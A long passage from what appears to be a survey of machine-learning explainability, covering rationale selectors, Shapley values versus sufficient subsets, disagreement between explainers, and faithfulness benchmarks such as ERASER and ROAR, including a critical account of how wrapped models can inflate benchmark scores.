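In the coin-toss example, SUWR must reveal c before it can use c to choose whether to reveal a or b. The paper proves that SUWR has no leakage and reports that it predicts as well as the best existing methods while selecting few features.

The drawback is that SUWR must use the same probabilities for its first choice on every input. This works for a table, where the first column to reveal might be the patient's troponin level, but much less well for text, because the most useful word can be anywhere in a review and SUWR can't search for it without revealing other words.

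### Interlocking

A selector can also end up with poor rationales without a private code. Early in training, its choices are close to random, and the predictor adapts to them. *You Only Forward Once* (Jiang, Duan and colleagues, 2023) describes how the predictor then overfits to uninformative text, and the selector learns to keep choosing that text because the predictor does best with it. Mo Yu and colleagues named this problem *interlocking* in 2021.

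Suppose a selector usually picks a remark about the bottle and rarely picks the phrase "ruby red". The predictor gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 (a loss of 0.36) when it receives the remark, but only 0.5 (a loss of 0.69) when it receives "ruby red", which it has rarely been trained on. Training therefore pushes the selector towards the remark. With more training on "ruby red", the predictor could reach 0.95 (a loss of 0.05), but the selector rarely picks that phrase. Both networks would have to change together to reach this lower loss, because changing either one alone doesn't help.

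One solution is to train the selector and the predictor separately. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain et al., 2020) proposes FRESH, which first trains a classifier on whole texts and scores each word by, for example, its attention weight or gradient. FRESH takes the highest-scoring words as the rationale, then trains a new predictor on the rationales alone. (Puli and colleagues use the same name for an evaluation score.) Jain and colleagues reported that FRESH predicted better than jointly trained models and was easier to train.

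FRESH prevents interlocking because the scores don't depend on the new predictor, and its training doesn't reward encoding the label in the choice of words. But the first classifier computes the scores from the whole text, so the choice of words can still carry information that the new predictor can learn to use. If "not" scores highest in "not good" but another word scores highest in "not bad", the predictor will learn that "not" alone means a negative review, as in Camburu's example. FRESH also takes its scores from attention or gradients, so the doubts about those as explanations apply to it too.

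Other researchers kept joint training but gave the predictor better information. A2R, from the paper that named interlocking, adds a second predictor that receives a soft rationale, in which each word has a graded weight instead of being either kept or dropped. This predictor can learn from text that the selector would have dropped.

Wei Liu and colleagues proposed three further changes in 2022 and 2023. FR makes the selector and predictor share one encoder, so the predictor's encoder also learns from full texts. MGR trains several selectors with different starting points, so the predictor can't adapt to the flaws of just one. DR limits how sharply the predictor's output can change with its input, which makes it harder to give opposite answers to two nearly identical, uninformative rationales. These methods are mainly meant to improve the rationale's agreement with human annotations. Better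 agreement can show that a selector no longer makes an obviously poor choice, but a plausible rationale can still encode the label through which words are selected.

Jiang and colleagues argue that these problems arise because the model predicts from the rationale alone. Their model, YOFO, processes the full text in the first layers of BERT, removes unimportant words in the middle layers, and predicts from the rest. They report gains of up to 18.4% in F1 over earlier methods. Like PLMR and MARE, however, YOFO does not guarantee that the prediction depends only on the rationale.

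In 2026, Dai and Goebel broke the deadlock by having a small model imitate a larger one's selections. Besides film reviews and CIFAR-10, they tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs they sorted into 20 classes. The models selected about 15% of each image. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Whole image | Rationale only | Rationale only, with a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
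| ViT Base | 94.7 | 83.0 | – |
| ViT Small | 94.4 | 77.9 | 84.5 |
| ViT Tiny | 90.3 | 64.5 | 77.7 |

Smaller models lose more accuracy when they predict from a rationale, as one would expect if small networks have more trouble escaping a poor start. Even ViT Base loses almost 12 points. Using it as a teacher recovers about 40% of the loss for ViT Small and half for ViT Tiny.

Dai and Goebel suggest that imitating a teacher also limits a student's ability to develop a private code, but their experiments don't test this. If the teacher's selections contained a code, a student that copied them would learn the code too, and its accuracy would rise just as it did in those experiments. Testing both teacher and student with EVAL-X would help settle the question.

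### Words that merely correlate with the label

A selector may also choose words that are irrelevant to the label but often occur with it. In the beer reviews, for example, a remark about a pleasant smell helps predict a high appearance rating. If the predictor uses that remark, the rationale correctly describes the model. It misleads only readers who take it as the reviewer's reason for the rating, or who expect the model to work equally well on beers that look good but smell bad.

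RCNN, L2X and INVASE are in effect trained to maximise the mutual information between the selected words and the label, which can't be used to tell causes from correlates. In *Invariant Rationalization*, Shiyu Chang and colleagues (2020) proposed selecting words whose relation to the label stays the same across *environments*, such as reviews from different sources.

Their method trains two predictors on the same rationale, one of which also knows the environment. If this knowledge helps, the relation between the rationale and the label must vary from one environment to another. The selector minimises

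L + λ(L − L_env)

where L is the loss of the predictor that doesn't know the environment and L_env is the loss of the one that does. (The second term counts only when it is positive.)

Suppose remarks about smell predict the appearance rating correctly in 95% of reviews from one website and 75% from another, while remarks about colour do so in 80% of reviews from both. With equally many reviews from each site, remarks about smell predict the rating correctly 85% of the time overall. Their loss is 0.42, against 0.50 for colour, so ordinary training would choose smell. A predictor that knows the website can lower the loss for smell to 0.38 but cannot lower the loss for colour. If this reduction is penalised with a weight λ above about 1.8, the selector does better by choosing colour.

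Chang and colleagues reported that their rationales agreed better with human judgement and that their models generalised better to new test conditions. However, the method requires someone to supply the environments, and the misleading correlation has to differ between them. If smell and appearance were correlated to the same degree on every website, the penalty would be zero for both and the selector would still choose smell.

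Liu and colleagues have criticised the mutual-information objective itself. In *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (2023), they observe that once the true causes of a label are known, its other correlates add no information about it. For example, once a reader knows everything a review says about a beer's looks, the remarks about smell reveal nothing more about the appearance rating, but the reverse isn't true. They therefore train the selector, without needing environments, so that the rejected words add as little as possible to what the rationale already reveals about the label.

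The difference from the older objective is smaller than it seems. For any fixed set of features S, with R for the rest,

I(X; Y) = I(X_S; Y) + I(X_R; Y | X_S)

The left side doesn't depend on S, so any set that maximises the first term on the right (the older objective) also minimises the second (the new one). If mutual information measures how much the rejected words add, the same set is best under both objectives, and a practical advantage would have to come from how training reaches it. In the example of the two websites, smell is the best choice under both if only one remark can be selected.

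*Breaking Free from MMI*, a 2025 paper by the same group, makes a different criticism, that mutual information has diminishing returns. Suppose one phrase in a review raises the probability of the right answer from 0.5 to 0.9, and a second raises it to 0.98. The first phrase lowers the loss by 0.59 and the second by only another 0.09, so training does little to make the selector include the second, although both support the label. The paper instead favours words that produce a large internal representation in the network, on the grounds that a network barely responds to input it can't use. It reports better rationales than methods based on mutual information, including on BERT. However, a strong internal response is only indirect evidence that a word affected the prediction, so this approach raises some of the same questions as other explanations based on a network's internals.

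*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) also shows that a selector can create a correlation that the data do not contain. Suppose "glass" occurs in half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones. If the selector picks it mostly from positive reviews, the predictor learns to treat "glass" as a sign of praise, and training then reinforces the selector's choice. This is both encoding and interlocking, and removing misleading correlations from the dataset beforehand would not prevent it. Liu and colleagues attack the predictor to find such correlations, then train it not to rely on them. They report better rationales on six text datasets and two graph datasets, but the method can only correct the correlations that the attack finds.

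### Training a model to agree with its own rationale

Camburu left open whether training could enforce the sufficiency condition that her "not good" model violates. Shahaf Bassan and colleagues (2025) do something close to this in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* In their method, sufficient subset training, a single network reads the whole input and returns a prediction and a set of features. The network then runs again with all other features masked or altered. Training penalises wrong predictions, differences between the two runs, and large sets.

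In Camburu's example, the second run would receive only "not" and return 0 instead of −0.8, so the model would have to add "good" to the rationale or change its behaviour. Bassan and colleagues report that their models produce smaller, more faithful sets than post-hoc searches do, in far less time, and predict about as well as ordinary models.

How well this prevents a private code depends on what replaces the masked features. If the replacement is a fixed neutral value, a network could learn that a lone period means a positive review and still pass the test. If the replacements are random words, the period would have to outweigh them, which would make it hard for the network to classify ordinary reviews correctly. For a similar reason, Senetaire and colleagues recommend random replacements when the selector and predictor are separate.

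Training makes agreement between the two runs likely, but doesn't guarantee it for a new input. A user can repeat the second run on that input, but agreement with one set of replacements doesn't prove that every other set would give the same prediction. Proving that requires a solver to search over all possible replacements.

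## Why weights and subsets give different explanations

Two explainers can both describe a model correctly and still give different explanations. Camburu and colleagues show this with a sentiment model that has four rules, checked in this order:

| If the review contains | Score |
|---|---|
| "very good" | 0.9 |
| "nice" | 0.7 |
| "good" | 0.6 |
| none of these | 0 |

The model gives "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good." a score of 0.9. The only minimal sufficient subset is {"very", "good"}, because "good" alone scores 0.6 and "very" alone scores 0.

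Shapley values give a different explanation. Only three words affect the score, so there are six orders in which to add them. The table shows how much adding each word changes the score.

| Order of joining | "good" | "nice" | "very" |
|---|---|---|---|
| nice, very, good | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 |
| nice, good, very | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| very, nice, good | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 |
| very, good, nice | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
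| good, nice, very | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| good, very, nice | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.417 | 0.367 | 0.117 |

"Nice" isn't in the subset, but it gets three times the weight of "very". Its weight comes from partial reviews that are missing "very" or "good". Deleting "nice" from the full review doesn't change the model's output.

Both explanations are valid. The subset contains the words that produce the score of 0.9 in the full review, while Shapley values average over all the partial reviews. Camburu and colleagues call both ground truths and criticise earlier work for implying that each prediction has only one. The difference is easy to miss because the two explanations often coincide, as they do for "The movie was good.", where both identify only "good".

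### What each form hides

Shapley values can hide redundancy. The same model gives "The movie was good, it was actually nice." a score of 0.7, with weights of 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good". A different model that simply added 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good" would get the same weights, but it would need both words to reach 0.7. Minimal sufficient subsets distinguish the two models, because the first model's subset is {"nice"} and the second's is {"nice", "good"}. But {"nice"} doesn't show that the first model would still have returned 0.6 without that word.

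Camburu and colleagues' other examples are models that score beer reviews and attach each sentiment word to the nearest aspect word, such as "taste" or "smell". "Amazing" counts as 1, "good" and "refreshing" as 0.6, "peculiar" as −0.3, "bad" as −0.6 and "horrible" as −1. If an aspect has several sentiment words, the model uses the strongest score when all the scores have the same sign and their sum when they don't. All scores stay between −1 and 1.

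One model adds up the scores of all the aspects. For "The beer has an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste." it returns 1 + 0.6 − 0.6 = 1. The subset {"amazing", "appearance"} is enough for a score of 1, so the explanation leaves out the smell and the taste, whose scores cancel. A reader would probably want to know about both. The Shapley values include them. Under the paper's rules, these values are 0.63 for "amazing", 0.33 for "good", −0.30 for "bad", 0.15 each for "appearance" and "smell", and 0.03 for "taste". (The paper prints 0.52 for "amazing", 0.40 for "good", −0.23 for "bad" and 0.12 for "appearance", which do not follow from its rules.) But these weights don't show that smell and taste cancel exactly, and they make "taste" look unimportant although the model treats all three aspects alike.

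Weights also don't show when several subsets are each sufficient. In the earlier example "Tastes good, refreshing.", the Shapley values are 0.4 for "Tastes" and 0.1 each for "good" and "refreshing". These values don't show whether the model needs both of the last two words or only one of them.

Masking itself causes some of the differences. Another model scores only the smell and returns −0.3 for "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell." The minimal sufficient subset, {"peculiar", "smell"}, describes the model well. The Shapley values are −0.29 for "smell", 0.26 for "Tastes", −0.14 for "horrible" and −0.13 for "peculiar". "Tastes" gets twice the weight of "peculiar" in magnitude because masking "Tastes" leaves "smell" as the nearest aspect to "horrible", and the score drops to −1.

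If "amazing" replaces "horrible", the prediction is still −0.3, but the weight of "Tastes" changes from 0.26 to −0.33. (The paper prints 0.02. That figure follows only if "amazing" and "peculiar" together score −0.7, whereas their sum is 0.7.)

Masking can also create false subsets. A model that scores only taste returns 1 for "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing." "Tastes" and either "amazing" are sufficient for this score, because the second "amazing" attaches to "Tastes" when "smell" is masked. The Shapley values are the better guide here, assigning 0.42 to the first "amazing" and 0.08 to the second.

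### Irrelevant features with large Shapley values

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) treats this kind of conflict as a flaw in Shapley values. It calls a feature *relevant* if the feature belongs to at least one sufficient reason (a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take), and *irrelevant* otherwise.

One example is a decision tree with four yes-or-no features. It behaves like an alarm that sounds when maintenance mode is off and exactly one of three sensors detects movement. If maintenance mode is off and no sensor detects movement, the alarm is silent. The three quiet sensors guarantee silence whether maintenance mode is on or off, so the maintenance switch is irrelevant in this case.

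For the Shapley values, m(S) is the alarm's average output over all combinations of the unknown features, each equally likely. The alarm sounds in 3 of the 16 combinations. Learning that maintenance mode is off raises the average from 3/16 to 3/8 if nothing is known about the sensors, and from 1/4 to 1/2 if one or two of them are known to be quiet. It stops making a difference only once all three are known to be quiet. The switch therefore gets the largest weight, 0.172, even though it is irrelevant, while each quiet sensor gets −0.120.

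Marques-Silva and Huang then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 61.7% of the functions, at least one input had an irrelevant feature with a larger absolute weight than a relevant one. This happened for about 10% of all inputs. An irrelevant feature outranked every other feature in 1.9% of the functions. They had raised the objection earlier in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such cases exist for any number of variables.

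One could argue that the signs make the weights interpretable, since the switch's positive weight means it pushed towards an alarm, against the actual outcome. Marques-Silva and Huang reply that the switch played no part in keeping the alarm silent or in any minimal change that would set it off. They also found that in 11.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one with the same sign.

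They conclude that Shapley values for explanation are "fundamentally flawed". This goes too far if the aim is to describe average effects. A feature's Shapley value is guaranteed to be zero only if the feature never changes m(S), and the maintenance switch often does. But their example shows the danger of reading a large weight as a reason for the prediction. A technician who used the weights to find out why the alarm stayed silent would look at the wrong part.

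### Changing what the Shapley formula averages

The same two researchers, with a co-author, later argued in *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) that the problem lies entirely in the *value function*, the rule that assigns a number to each set of features. The usual rule assigns the model's average output. They propose rules based on whether the prediction stays the same, and report that these avoid all the known problem cases.

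*The Explanation Game* (2025) continues this work with a value function inspired by the Shapley–Shubik index of voting power. In that index, a coalition of voters has value 1 if it can win and 0 otherwise. Similarly, a set of features has value 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the alarm example, only sets that contain all three sensors have value 1, so each sensor gets a weight of 1/3 and the switch gets 0.

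The same idea gives "very" and "good" weights of 0.5 each and "nice" a weight of 0 when applied to Camburu and colleagues' first review, with masking in place of a guarantee. These weights no longer conflict with the subset, but they don't show that "nice" would have kept the score at 0.7, because they measure how often a feature completes a sufficient set rather than how much it changes the score.

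*Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) also turns subsets into weights, but rules out Shapley values because they depend on sets other than the minimal ones. However, a full list of the minimal sets determines which other sets guarantee the prediction, since any set that contains a sufficient reason also guarantees it. The main difficulty is producing the full list. For users of the existing SHAP software, Létoffé and colleagues suggest a smaller modification that removes some of the problems with little loss of speed.

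### Whether a small change would help

A rejected loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would raise the model's score. A sufficient subset that includes income doesn't answer this, because it doesn't show the direction of income's effect. A weight has a sign, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for many methods a positive weight on income doesn't answer the question either.

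Their main theorem covers every method, including SHAP and integrated gradients, that has both completeness (the weights add up to the change from the baseline) and *linearity*. Linearity requires that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's weight depends only on that feature's function.

Three small models illustrate the difficulty. Each scores applicants by income alone, and its score changes linearly between the incomes shown. The applicant earns $50,000, and the baseline is an income of $0. Because income is the only feature, completeness requires its weight to equal the score at $50,000 minus the score at $0.

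| Model | $0 | $40,000 | $50,000 | $60,000 | Weight of income | Effect of a small raise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | higher score |
| B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | lower score |
| C | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 | higher score |

Models A and B give income the same weight, but a raise helps the applicant under one and hurts them under the other. Models A and C behave identically near the applicant's income, but their weights differ because their scores at $0 differ. By linearity, the same problem arises in models with many features, since income can affect the score separately from the other features.

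The theorem generalises this to any two ways in which a model might respond to a feature near the input. Suppose a user tries to tell from the weights which of the two is true. Let the specificity be the share of correct answers that the user can guarantee when the first is true, and the sensitivity the share when the second is true. Then

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin already achieves a sum of 1. The theorem requires a baseline that includes values outside the neighbourhood of interest, and a class of models flexible enough to behave differently inside and outside that neighbourhood. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second requirement.

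The theorem shows that having both properties does not make a method useful for these questions. Sarpong and Commey describe it as proof that no method can have a small set of desirable properties at once, but SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

This kind of guarantee covers the worst case, so it doesn't show how often the weights mislead for models that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that, for a simple family of one-feature models with random coefficients, the sign of the weight disagrees with the direction of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. In addition, they trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets and tested two tasks: deciding whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and finding the features to which the output is most sensitive.

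SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost all these tests. On some of the tabular tasks, plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) did much better. On images, no method clearly beat guessing. The tests favour methods that measure behaviour near the input, because both tasks concern changes of up to 10% of a feature's range. But people use SHAP for such questions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers interpreted Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival.

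*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) responds with its own impossibility result. It argues that the result from Bilodeau and colleagues requires complex models with many linear pieces, whereas ordinary weights fail even on very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. This overstates the contrast, because the counterexamples in the 2022 paper need only a few pieces. *Sum-of-Parts* also proposes giving weights to groups of features instead of single features, and it proves that grouped weights can represent functions that weights on single features can't.

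Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of defining the question precisely and running the model on changed inputs, such as a slightly higher income for the loan applicant. This takes many runs when many features can change together. They calculate that a test of whether a model responds to a group of ten pixels needs about 20,000 runs to reach a sensitivity above 90%, even when the model's output can't change abruptly.

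### How often explainers disagree in practice

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explainers. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought the weights were not comparable across methods, so they looked at the top features, their order and their signs.

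Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into measures. *Feature agreement* is the fraction of the top k features that two explanations have in common, and *rank agreement* counts only the shared features that have the same position in both. They compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on two tabular datasets, a set of news texts and a set of photographs.

On the news texts, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words. Feature agreement was higher on COMPAS, a table of criminal defendants with seven features, but the comparison used only the top five, and two random choices of five from seven have an average feature agreement of 0.71. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely when they used the same superpixels, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

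Random sampling explains little of this disagreement. Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the explanations settled, and for COMPAS they computed the Shapley values exactly. The pattern of disagreement also suggests that the methods measure different things. On tabular data, gradient × input consistently agreed with integrated gradients, and the plain gradient with SmoothGrad, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. Only the first pair multiplies gradients by the feature's value or its distance from a baseline.

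In a separate study, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions and chose which to rely on when the two disagreed. They chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient × input in 7%. Some cited a method's theory or how recent it was, and others chose the explanation that matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favors plausible explanations, so a developer could discard the one that exposes a fault.

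The paper reports that 86% of respondents either used arbitrary rules of thumb in their own work or didn't know how to resolve disagreements. The figure is based on 14 people: seven had personal rules, five had no method and two used a measure of faithfulness. This sample is too small to estimate how common each response is.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explainers agree about them, and the amount of agreement can be adjusted. This could make explanations easier to use, but agreement doesn't prove that they are faithful, because two methods with the same flaw can agree on a wrong explanation. The approach also doesn't help with a model that is already in use.

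### Choosing an explanation for a question

A disagreement may not need resolving if the explanations answer different questions.

| Question | What to use |
|---|---|
| Which features are enough for this prediction? | minimal sufficient subsets, preferably all of them |
| How much does each feature add, averaged over partial inputs? | Shapley values |
| Would a small change to a feature raise the output? | the gradient for very small changes, otherwise runs of the model on changed inputs |
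| What happens if one particular feature is missing? | one run of the model without it |

Camburu and colleagues suggest using weights and subsets together. For the review that contains "good" and "nice", the subset {"nice"} shows that "good" is redundant, and the weight of 0.3 shows that the model responds to "good" when "nice" is missing. For the beer with an amazing appearance, the subset shows that the appearance alone accounts for the score of 1, and the weights show that the model also responded to the smell and the taste. A user who sees both explanations can infer that the effects of smell and taste cancelled out. Camburu and colleagues leave the question of whether people benefit from seeing both to future user studies.

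The same distinction matters when researchers compare explainers. Chen and colleagues tested L2X, and Yoon and colleagues tested INVASE, against Shapley methods on synthetic data. Camburu and colleagues accept that both kinds of ground truth agree on those datasets, but object that neither group mentions this condition. On the review with "nice" and "very good", an exact Shapley calculation ranks "nice" second, so it would lose points on a benchmark that accepted only {"very", "good"}.

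## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Researchers know which features determine the label in synthetic data, but not in real reviews or photographs. The easiest substitute is to ask people which parts of an input support the right label and compare the explanations with their answers. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) assembled seven text datasets, including film reviews, yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages and articles on clinical trials. In each, people had marked the evidence for the correct label. An explanation scores well if it contains the marked words and few others. On the six datasets with several annotators per text, people agreed fairly well, with an average Cohen's kappa between 0.62 and 0.85 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

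The marks are therefore a good guide to what people find convincing, but they contain no information about the model. DeYoung and colleagues acknowledge this and treat agreement with the marks as a measure of plausibility only. Camburu objects to the related assumption that an accurate model must be using sensible evidence. One test she describes uses a network that reads the start of a sentence and predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. The test is based on the assumption that an accurate network must have found the subject. But a network that copied the number of the nearest noun would also be right about "The keys to the old cabinets". A faithful explanation of that network would highlight "cabinets", but it would be scored as wrong because the expected answer is "keys".

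### The ERASER scores

To measure faithfulness, DeYoung and colleagues delete words and observe the model. Let r be the words in the explanation and m the probability of the class that the model predicts from the whole text x. Then

sufficiency = m(r) − m(x)

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

Higher is better for both. (The original benchmark subtracts the other way round for sufficiency. The version here follows *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*.)

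That paper gives the example "I like this movie. The acting is great." The model predicts a positive review with a probability of 0.7, which falls to 0.4 without the explanatory words, so comprehensiveness is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. If the explanatory words alone gave a probability of 0.65, sufficiency would be 0.65 − 0.7 = −0.05, meaning that these words were almost enough for the prediction.

The scores can only be compared between explanations of similar length. An explanation that contains the whole review has a sufficiency of 0 and as high a comprehensiveness as deleting every word can produce, but it doesn't show which words mattered to the prediction.

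### Retraining on masked inputs

If a model's confidence drops when its input is cut to "I this movie. The acting is.", the model may have lost the words it relied on, or it may be reacting to a kind of text it never encountered in training. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large the second effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained from the start on photographs masked in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed to classify the photographs was still there, but the original network could not use it.

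Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), therefore retrains the network before measuring anything:

1. Use the explainer to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10% with the average colour in all of them.
3. Train a new network on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Repeat this five times, because training runs vary.
4. Do the same for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.

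The faster accuracy falls as the top-ranked features are removed, the better the explainer. Hooker and colleagues first checked this test on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. They used the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 useless features were gone.

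On three large collections of photographs, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad made the rankings worse, but squaring its noisy estimates before averaging them made the rankings much better. So did VarGrad, which uses the variance of the noisy estimates instead of their average. The test takes a lot of computation, because comparing 18 methods at five levels of masking, with five repeats, requires training 450 networks per collection.

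A more basic flaw in ROAR, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, is that it tests a different network from the one that was explained. In the earlier example of a model that relies only on "bottle", which always appears together with "cap", a faithful explainer ranks "bottle" first. Once "bottle" is removed, a new model can learn to use "cap" and be just as accurate, so the correct explanation looks worthless. Hooker and colleagues reply that testing at several levels of removal should reveal the redundancy, because accuracy will fall sharply once all the redundant features are gone. That would show that the features are redundant, but not which of them the original model used.

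*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports another problem, a persistent bias towards blurry explanations in ROAR and in a later variant called ROAD. Smoothing an explainer's maps could therefore improve its score, whether or not it made the maps more faithful.

### Raising the scores without better explanations

Jennifer Hsia and colleagues, who wrote *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed that a developer can exploit the strangeness of masked inputs. They trained a classifier to recognise whether an input is a whole text, the explanatory words alone, or a text without its explanatory words. They then put a wrapper around the original model that works as follows:

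- For a whole text, it returns the original model's prediction.
- For explanatory words alone, it returns a probability of 1 for the class they were meant to explain.
- For a text without its explanatory words, it returns a probability of 0 for that class.

Predictions and explanations for ordinary texts stay the same, but the scores rise. In the film example, comprehensiveness would go from 0.3 to 0.7 and sufficiency from −0.05 to 0.3. Their sum would be 1, the maximum, because comprehensiveness cannot exceed m(x) and sufficiency cannot exceed 1 − m(x).

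The table gives comprehensiveness on film reviews and on BoolQ, the yes/no questions in ERASER. Each explanation is the top 10% of the words.

| Explanation | Film reviews | With wrapper | BoolQ | With wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

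Random words with the wrapper scored better than every real explainer without it. The paper reports identical figures for random words on both datasets, so one row may be a copying error. Sufficiency hardly changed on the film reviews, where the model was already highly confident when given only the explanatory words. Hsia and colleagues also obtained optimal EVAL-X scores with selectors that simply encode the label.

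This is most damaging for a public benchmark where each team submits its own model and explanations. If every explainer must explain the same fixed model, nobody can add a wrapper. Even then, the scores depend on how the model handles inputs that no user would give it, and an ordinary model may handle them oddly by accident.

### Camburu's test with a partly known model

Camburu avoids both retraining and human marks by choosing a target model that reveals some of the words it uses. RCNN's predictor receives only the words that its selector picks, so the unselected words ought to be irrelevant. But as her "not good" example showed, the selector can react to words that it doesn't pass on, and it can also pick words that the predictor doesn't need. She therefore keeps only reviews in which the selection passes two checks:

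1. Train one RCNN for each of three aspects of the beer reviews: appearance, aroma and palate.
2. Run the model again on the selected words S alone. Keep the review only if the selector picks all of S again. The predictor then receives the same words as before, so m(S) = m(x).
3. Remove each selected word in turn and run the predictor on the others. A word is *independently relevant* if its removal changes the prediction by at least 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is half a star. Keep the review only if it has at least one such word.
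4. Have the explainer rank all the words in the remaining reviews. It makes an error whenever it ranks an unselected word above an independently relevant one.

The table shows how much the checks remove. The second column of percentages refers to the reviews that passed the first check.

| Aspect | Selection changed | No independently relevant word | Reviews kept | Selected words per review | Independently relevant words |
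|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 15.9% | 73.2% | 20,508 | 16.9 | 1.33 |
| Aroma | 72.0% | 58.0% | 7,621 | 11.2 | 1.16 |
| Palate | 39.2% | 66.5% | 16,494 | 9.1 | 1.21 |

Only about 23%, 12% and 20% of the reviews pass the checks. Camburu made them strict so that the test would not wrongly penalise an explainer. For many of the reviews she dropped in step 2, the new selection differed but the prediction hardly changed, so a looser check would have kept more reviews.

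She tested LIME, KernelSHAP and L2X with three measures of error:

- *Wrong first word*: the percentage of reviews in which the explainer ranks an unselected word first.
- *Any misranking*: the percentage in which at least one unselected word ranks above an independently relevant one.
- *Misranked words*: the average number of unselected words that rank above the lowest-ranked independently relevant word.

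A perfect explainer would score 0 on all three.

| Aspect | Explainer | Wrong first word | Any misranking | Misranked words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | LIME | 4.2% | 24.4% | 7.02 |
| Appearance | KernelSHAP | 4.7% | 16.8% | 1.16 |
| Appearance | L2X | 6.6% | 28.9% | 3.54 |
| Aroma | LIME | 14.8% | 32.1% | 12.74 |
| Aroma | KernelSHAP | 4.2% | 13.5% | 0.83 |
| Aroma | L2X | 13.0% | 31.6% | 4.41 |
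| Palate | LIME | 2.9% | 13.9% | 3.48 |
| Palate | KernelSHAP | 2.7% | 9.2% | 9.25 |
| Palate | L2X | 12.8% | 29.8% | 3.70 |

All three explainers do far better than chance. About nine words in ten are unselected, so a random ranking would put an unselected word first about 90% of the time. But the errors are still common enough to matter. In about one in seven explanations of aroma ratings, LIME gives the top rank to a word the predictor never received.

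The thesis's figures for KernelSHAP on palate can't all be right. It reports an average of 9.25 misranked words with a standard deviation of 9.70, but if only 9.2% of reviews contain a misranking, that average would require a standard deviation of at least 29. The apparent advantage of LIME and L2X on this measure therefore means little.

In one palate review, RCNN selected only the word "gorgeous". LIME gave that word a weight of almost zero, and L2X left it out of its top five, which included "mouthfeel", "lacing", "and" and a comma. A person would expect "mouthfeel" to matter for palate, so a comparison with human marks might have counted L2X's mistake as correct.

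### Why the results are not a full ranking of the explainers

Camburu calls these sanity tests. An explainer that fails has a problem, but one that passes could still be unfaithful. The tests check the position of only one or two words per review, because nobody knows what order the rest should be in. They also don't count it as an error when an explainer ranks an unneeded selected word above an independently relevant one.

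The test also favours explainers that look for sufficient subsets over those that measure average effects. For the earlier review with "nice" and "very good", a selector might leave out "nice", and the test would penalise a Shapley explanation for ranking "nice" above "very". Yet L2X, which looks for a sufficient subset, did worse than LIME and KernelSHAP on most of the measures. Camburu suggests that RCNN may have selected most of the redundant words, or that the reviews contained few of them. L2X also selects a fixed number of words, which may have lowered its scores. She set this number to the average that people had marked for each of the three aspects (23, 18 and 13), which was more than RCNN selected.

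Some of the penalties may be wrong. A review can contain another sufficient set of words, or two unselected words whose effects cancel out, and an explainer that ranks those words highly is not clearly mistaken. Camburu proposes running the model on the unselected words alone. If the prediction matches the original, the unselected words contain another sufficient subset. If it differs from the prediction for an empty text, they contain at least one redundant word. She had not yet added these checks, and they would not detect a sufficient set that shares a word with the selection.

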